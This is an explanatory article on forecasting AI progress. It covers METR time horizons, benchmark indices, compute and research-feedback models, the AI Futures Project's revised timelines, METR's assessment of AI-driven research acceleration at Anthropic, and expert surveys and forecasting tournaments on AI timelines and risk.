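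Replacing tasks that have become too easy takes a lot of labor, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains. Timing two people on each of thirty month-long tasks would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of one person's work, not counting failed attempts. Other tests have also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench, which leave later models little or no room to score higher, however much better they are.

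### Judgement and work inside companies

METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder to do when success is ill-defined or takes months to appear. The November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Kapoor, who had objected to using exams as milestones, welcomed the more creative tests.

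The first task set a high standard that many human researchers might not meet either. But to automate AI research, AI would have to design useful tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) got a similar result at the research group Epoch AI. She gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the 80% horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) that he derived from benchmark scores was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, he derived a horizon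 of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a gap in its own data between checkable tasks and judgement.

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was converted from a different index, not measured by METR. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, it corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times the working week that METR reportedly found for GPT-6 Astra. Using that week instead gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and reduces the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to about 40-fold, which is still large.

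One criticism Naam responds to concerns impossible tasks, which could greatly affect an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% (an invented figure) of the requests staff give to an AI are impossible, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. The model must then succeed on 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. With β at 0.86, its 80% horizon is 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon on the possible tasks, instead of five times. Impossible requests alone would then account for a fivefold difference in the 80% horizon.

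Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, which is also why Naam used little or no data from it.

METR's own explanations give reason to expect a gap of this size. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it found that models do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't imply that a model can do a week of ordinary office work.

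Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If this continues, the delay will lengthen and METR's line will be a poor guide to when AI can do the work of a research department. Four months of data from one company can't establish such a trend, but this is the part of Naam's argument that could most weaken the extrapolation.

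### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test can tell models apart only while their scores are neither near zero nor near 100%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now pass through that middle range too quickly for any single test to show a long-run trend. It therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

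One method gives each model a number for its capability and each test a number for its difficulty, and links the two with an S-shaped curve much like METR's. A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. If an old model and a newer one both took test A, and the newer one and the latest both took test B, the method can compare the old model with the latest even though they share no test. New tests can therefore replace those that have become too easy without breaking the series.

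GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the combined score hides a difference between fields. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index's main weakness is its units. Unlike an hour of human work, a point on the index has no meaning outside the test, and a ten-point rise may not bring the same practical gain at 160 as at 120. Another scale could rank the models in the same order but show an accelerating rise instead of a steady one. The index is also only partly independent of METR's measurements, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

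### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more independent measure because researchers can calculate it without human timings or pass marks. In pretraining, an earlier stage of development, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each piece, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51.

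Standard scaling laws predict that if computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss will fall more and more slowly. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss, the part that better models could still eliminate. If that share is 20% (an invented figure), an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls by 0.20 after the first tenfold increase and by 0.16 after the second. If the loss began to fall faster, something besides the usual growth in computing power would probably have changed.

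A lower loss does not translate directly into an ability to do particular work. But a faster fall in loss would make it less likely that METR's trend only reflects companies getting better at training models for tests, because a base model gets its loss before that kind of training begins.

### What a trend can show about a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a point at which progress sped up and found one on three of four measures. Those three mostly concern programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests unusual machine-learning problems. This is weak evidence against a general acceleration, because the WeirdML V2 series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch also warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on skills that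 are harder to check.

Even when the pace of progress clearly changes, more than one trend can fit the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

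Those two descriptions lead to different forecasts, because a jump adds a fixed amount once while a steeper slope adds more every month. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have only a few data points for choosing between them.

Waiting for more data reveals a change in trend, but slowly. Suppose horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months and the doubling time returns to seven months. After seven months the horizon will have doubled, whereas the faster trend would have multiplied it by 3.8. These results differ by a factor of 1.9, and METR's measurements often have an error of a factor of two in either direction. After 14 months the difference is a factor of 3.7, which is much easier to see. A planner could therefore work from the wrong trend for about a year before the data made the mistake obvious.

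A good fit to past data also doesn't rule out a later slowdown. Steady doubling fitted METR's data through March 2025 much better than either straight-line growth or growth faster than steady doubling. But growth that will eventually level off looks almost the same as steady doubling in its early stages, and forecasters can't tell from the early data where the levelling will begin.

Forecasters have been surprised in both directions. In early 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 arrived that month with a horizon of about two hours. Progress was faster than expected on questions that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Researchers who extrapolated from data covering 2019 to April 2026 gave a median forecast that the horizon on such questions could exceed 7 minutes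 by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026.

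## Models of compute, research effort and feedback

A trend line leaves out the causes of progress, so a planner can't use it to predict what would happen if chip production fell behind demand or if AI took over the work of AI researchers. Some forecasters model these causes directly. They can change one assumption and see how far the forecast date moves, but they need values for many quantities that nobody has measured well.

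### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation somebody would be able and willing to buy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

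Cotra assumed that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10²⁴ operations to train. Because AI learns far less efficiently than people do, Cotra also used other "anchors". The largest was the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She weighted the anchors by judgement.

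She then projected what a developer could afford. This depends on spending, on how many operations a dollar buys, and on how efficiently algorithms use them. The combined quantity is called effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold every *k* years, and training needs *M* times as much as a developer can afford today, the wait is

*k* × log₁₀ *M* years

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is 2 and *M* is one million, so the wait is 12 years. If the brain is a hundred times faster than assumed, *M* rises at least a hundredfold and the wait becomes at least 16 years. But a larger model also needs more training data, and in the versions that Cotra weighted most heavily, the data grew with the model's size raised to the power 0.8. The same error then multiplies *M* by about 4,000, and the wait becomes about 19 years. Published estimates of the brain's speed differ by more than a hundredfold,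 so this parameter alone can move the date by a decade or more.

Cotra's median forecast was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform society, a lower bar than she had used before.

The projection of what developers can afford is also uncertain. If investment kept growing at its past rate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would exist around 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computers adds a year to the time needed to build the next one, which delays the cluster until around 2035. Training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their computers, but that would leave a smaller share for the experiments researchers use to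 find better algorithms.

### When AI does the research

Cotra's 2020 model assumed that algorithms would improve at rates she chose in advance. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI changes those rates. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and effective compute rises, which lets AI take over more tasks. With his preferred settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

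A single equation captures most of the dispute about this feedback loop. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the research effort going into it. The growth rate of *S* is

*g* = *c* × *R*ᵃ / *S*ᵇ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how much faster progress becomes when effort increases, and *b* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about half. While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring just to hold *g* steady, because *S* keeps rising.

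If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S* raised to the power *a* − *b*. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if *a* is larger than *b* and fades if *a* is smaller.

| *a* | *b* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months |
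|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 81 months |

The exponents in the table are invented, but they show how a modest disagreement about *b* can change the forecast from a two-year takeoff to one of nearly seven years. In the first row, infinitely many more doublings would occur within another eight months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then.

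Forecasters can estimate *a*/*b* from history. When growth is steady, *R*ᵃ must rise as fast as *S*ᵇ, so *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency had doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2 and the loop would speed up. Both growth rates are hard to measure, however. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises an argument by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments would help most. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that leading philosophical defences of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. In terms of the equation, defenders would need more than a historical average to show that *a* stays above *b* through many doublings.

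Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power available for experiments. Ten times as much labour with the same chips gives 3.5 times as much progress. Some economists and AI researchers expect a stricter limit, where extra labour eventually adds almost nothing without more chips.

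### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 about AI that rapidly improves itself. Its current model combines a forecast of when AI will automate coding with a feedback loop like the one above. The inputs include computing power for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and a measure of how good AI already is at coding. The project took some values from data, guessed the rest, and runs many simulations with different values to produce a range of dates for several milestones.

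| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

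In the December 2025 version, the first stage extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a length that the forecasters thought would amount to an Automated Coder. The model adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that later doublings are easier.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher and depends on what the project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An Automated Coder lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has a limited number of chips to run them on, and better taste lets it learn more from each one.

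In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The project tested whether better research taste alone, with no extra chips or coding ability, would make each doubling of the research speed-up faster than the last. At the median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got faster. Takeoff can still be quick in the other simulations because the model also includes growth in computing power. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

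In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to it. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

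The result depends heavily on how much AI already helps. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR experiment with programmers, which gives a date of spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which gives January 2027 when combined with a doubling time of three and a half months that the project derived from staff surveys. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weak support, because he guessed the parameters of all three, and the project acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

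### What was wrong with the first model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long criticism of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One objection concerned the model's faster version, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total. So the forecast time horizon becomes infinite by the same date whether today's AI models can do an hour of work or only a second of it.

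Lifland corrected some mistakes in response but kept the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project defends it by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, at which point the horizon has no upper limit. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards some day, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun. In December 2025, replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling made Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, moving it to 2034. By August 2026, the project listed disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the method.

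The project found further errors when it rebuilt the model. With median settings, the original model had predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had in effect assumed that ideas do not get harder to find, so that *b* is zero and a lasting doubling of research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. Another year each came from including the computing power that experiments need, projecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising parameters.

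Most of the five-year change therefore came from mistakes and omissions that the forecasters could have found in April 2025 without new evidence. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder at the time was 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain unknown errors. In December 2025 he again added time for this reason, moving the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

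Forecasts then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The reasons included METR's revised task set and results from newer models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If the feedback loop holds, progress should speed up once AI does enough of the research. METR looked for this speed-up inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, although METR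 did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR estimates that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times is still plausible. The main published evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

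Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that it might soon.

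Readers can check little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company described, as quoted by METR, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists among the missing material key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

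METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. It also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Sarma and colleagues want influential AI models and forecasts to face independent, adversarial testing, as climate models do. METR's work is independent, but a second team could not repeat the analysis from what is public. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

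In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From 2030 to 2027

Few forecasters had expected so large an effect so soon. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

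They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

| Forecast made | Estimate | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Model, accelerating curve | Superhuman coder | January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Model, steady doubling | Superhuman coder | September 2028 |
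| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | New model, Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

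A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's view changed by more than the five years between his two dates. A government that scheduled its emergency team around his December 2025 median would have had over six years to prepare, but his median eleven months later would have left it about one year.

Several methods support the new date. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters handle uncertain parameters. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-up its staff report gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also filtered their simulations, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these simulations was February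 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

Filtering is a sensible way to update a model, but here it relies on a small set of simulations from a model whose predictions had just been off. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. If the model's structure is wrong, the simulations that pass the filter may match November's speed-up for the wrong reasons. The other methods' agreement is less independent than it seems, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it.

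### How much faster are the researchers?

A company that improves its models twice as fast must be making its researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate in steps. She was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes half of capability growth. If total growth doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, the contribution from algorithms must triple. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, their contribution must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

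Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally and experiments have not increased, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers have also used up more of the easy ideas after several months of faster progress, so Cotra arrives at a labour uplift of roughly ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would be far more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

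The match with staff reports offers limited reassurance because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though METR believes the tools have since become more helpful. Separately, Cotra's squaring step would be wrong if Anthropic had greatly increased the number of experiments it could run.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more chips for experiments once AI made them faster, because it had a strong incentive to do so. Counting those chips would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's equation, tripling software progress through labour alone takes 7.4 times as much labour. If compute for experiments also triples, three times as much labour is enough. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different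 quantity from the compute used for experiments.

Whether the acceleration came from software or from extra chips matters for a forecast, even if AI was the reason for buying the chips and so arguably still caused the acceleration. Software gains can feed on themselves within months, while extra chips cost money and take time to build. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration would slow when the supply of chips did, and a government could slow it by restricting compute for research.

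In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. Such acceleration requires three links in the feedback loop to be strong enough: better AI must supply more research labour, that labour must add to total research effort even when chips are scarce, and that effort must produce better AI.

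METR's findings bear mostly on the first link. About two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more research labour than Davidson would have predicted. The findings count against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in compute, but they don't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds plausible, that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. The third link looks a little stronger than before, since some of the acceleration seems to have come from AI research becoming easier. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way", and is less convinced than Lifland and colleagues that there will be an intelligence explosion.

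### Limits to parallel research

Even if AI does all the research, there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process several times. Standard models of automated research have no such limit, so in the equation above, a large enough *R* produces any growth rate.

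Trammell argues that AI research has the same problem. Some experiments consist of computations that must run one after another, so more chips do not speed them up. A million AI researchers would also need a million different useful things to do, and would have to learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so they are likely to try many of the same ideas.

He therefore adds a ceiling on useful research effort, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve. The growth rate then depends on the smaller of the available effort and the ceiling. In the table's case where *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, progress accelerates, and a ceiling that rises at least as fast as *S* doesn't change that. If the ceiling rises only in proportion to *S*^0.8, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At *S*^0.67 growth is steady, and at lower exponents it slows.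 Finding *a* above *b* in historical data would no longer be enough to predict an explosion.

Trammell claims only that the ceiling could bind. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. He expects this to raise the ceiling sharply when AI first replaces human researchers. Better research taste would also speed up research without adding researchers, and taste drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model.

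Researchers could measure the height of the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The experimenters would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then test how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

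## Surveys, tournaments and prediction markets

The models of AI research depend on quantities that their builders partly guessed. Surveys, tournaments and prediction markets instead collect people's judgements of the outcome directly. The results depend on who answers, how the organisers word the question and combine the answers, and what participants gain by being right.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know the technology better than most people, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to take a job there.

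### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey had published at one of two leading conferences. In 2023 the group expanded to six publication venues and wrote to every author it could reach. It counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

With a response rate that low, the people who reply may differ from those who don't. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group paid respondents $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people worried about AI. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected HLMI sooner, so their underrepresentation would make the combined date slightly too late.

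Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become that likely. The other half were given three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each. Grace and colleagues report that the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second within 34. The published 50% date of 2047 combines these two answers, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057.

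To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves at each date. A combined 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could therefore mean that nearly every respondent gave it about 10%, or that one in ten was certain of it and the rest ruled it out.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI even odds moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date had moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, but the full automation date had moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon", so the much-quoted 2047 date reflects what researchers thought in October 2023.

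### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

In all three published surveys, researchers expected full automation of jobs to become feasible more than sixty years after HLMI. It should be feasible by the time HLMI arrives, or soon after, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. A difference in temperament between the groups is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about full automation.

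The two questions were introduced differently. Before people were asked about full automation, they gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a midwife or a diplomat will probably give a later date than someone who hasn't thought of a particular job. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences as possible reasons the answers differed.

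The gap also looks larger because the combined curve for full automation is flatter than the one for HLMI. The probability of full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. For HLMI it rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year. If a change of wording made everyone five points less confident, the HLMI date would be two or three years later and the full-automation date about ten years later. The flat curve also partly explains the 48-year shift in the full-automation date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

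But this explains only part of the gap. If the chance of full automation rose by half a percentage point a year, it would be about 15% by 2047, against 50% for HLMI. The same population therefore gave very different probabilities for nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered during their career. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answer. This slightly favours the earlier date, though progress may slow as a field approaches human-level performance. The surveys are better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations towards earlier dates in 2023 than of any particular date.

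### Rewarding accuracy

AI Impacts pays respondents the same whatever they answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues warn in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that people may then use a forecast to express what they want. In a survey described by Sandle in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. A researcher with that view might give an early date as a warning.

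Organisers can discourage this with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the true chance is *q* expects a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

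which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

A scoring rule needs an outcome, so it can't reward a forecast about 2100 within anyone's working life. One substitute is to pay people for predicting what other forecasters will say. That gives them a reason to think carefully about other people's views, but it also rewards a mistake that everyone shares.

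### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used both kinds of reward and tested whether argument could bring informed people closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The participants were 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

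They worked from June to October. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next combined these into mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. These were the final medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
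| Human extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| Catastrophe of that size caused by AI | 2% | 12% (AI experts) |

Months of discussion had little effect on the gap between the groups, partly because they disagreed much less about the next few years than about the end of the century, so no result due soon could show either side to be wrong. They also differed on the burden of proof. Many superforecasters started from the historical rate of events that kill a large share of humanity and wanted strong evidence before moving far from it, while many AI experts thought a machine more capable than people would make that rate irrelevant. This is the reference-class problem again, and exchanging more facts about AI does not solve it.

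In a follow-up project, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated for eight weeks. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at about 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harm.

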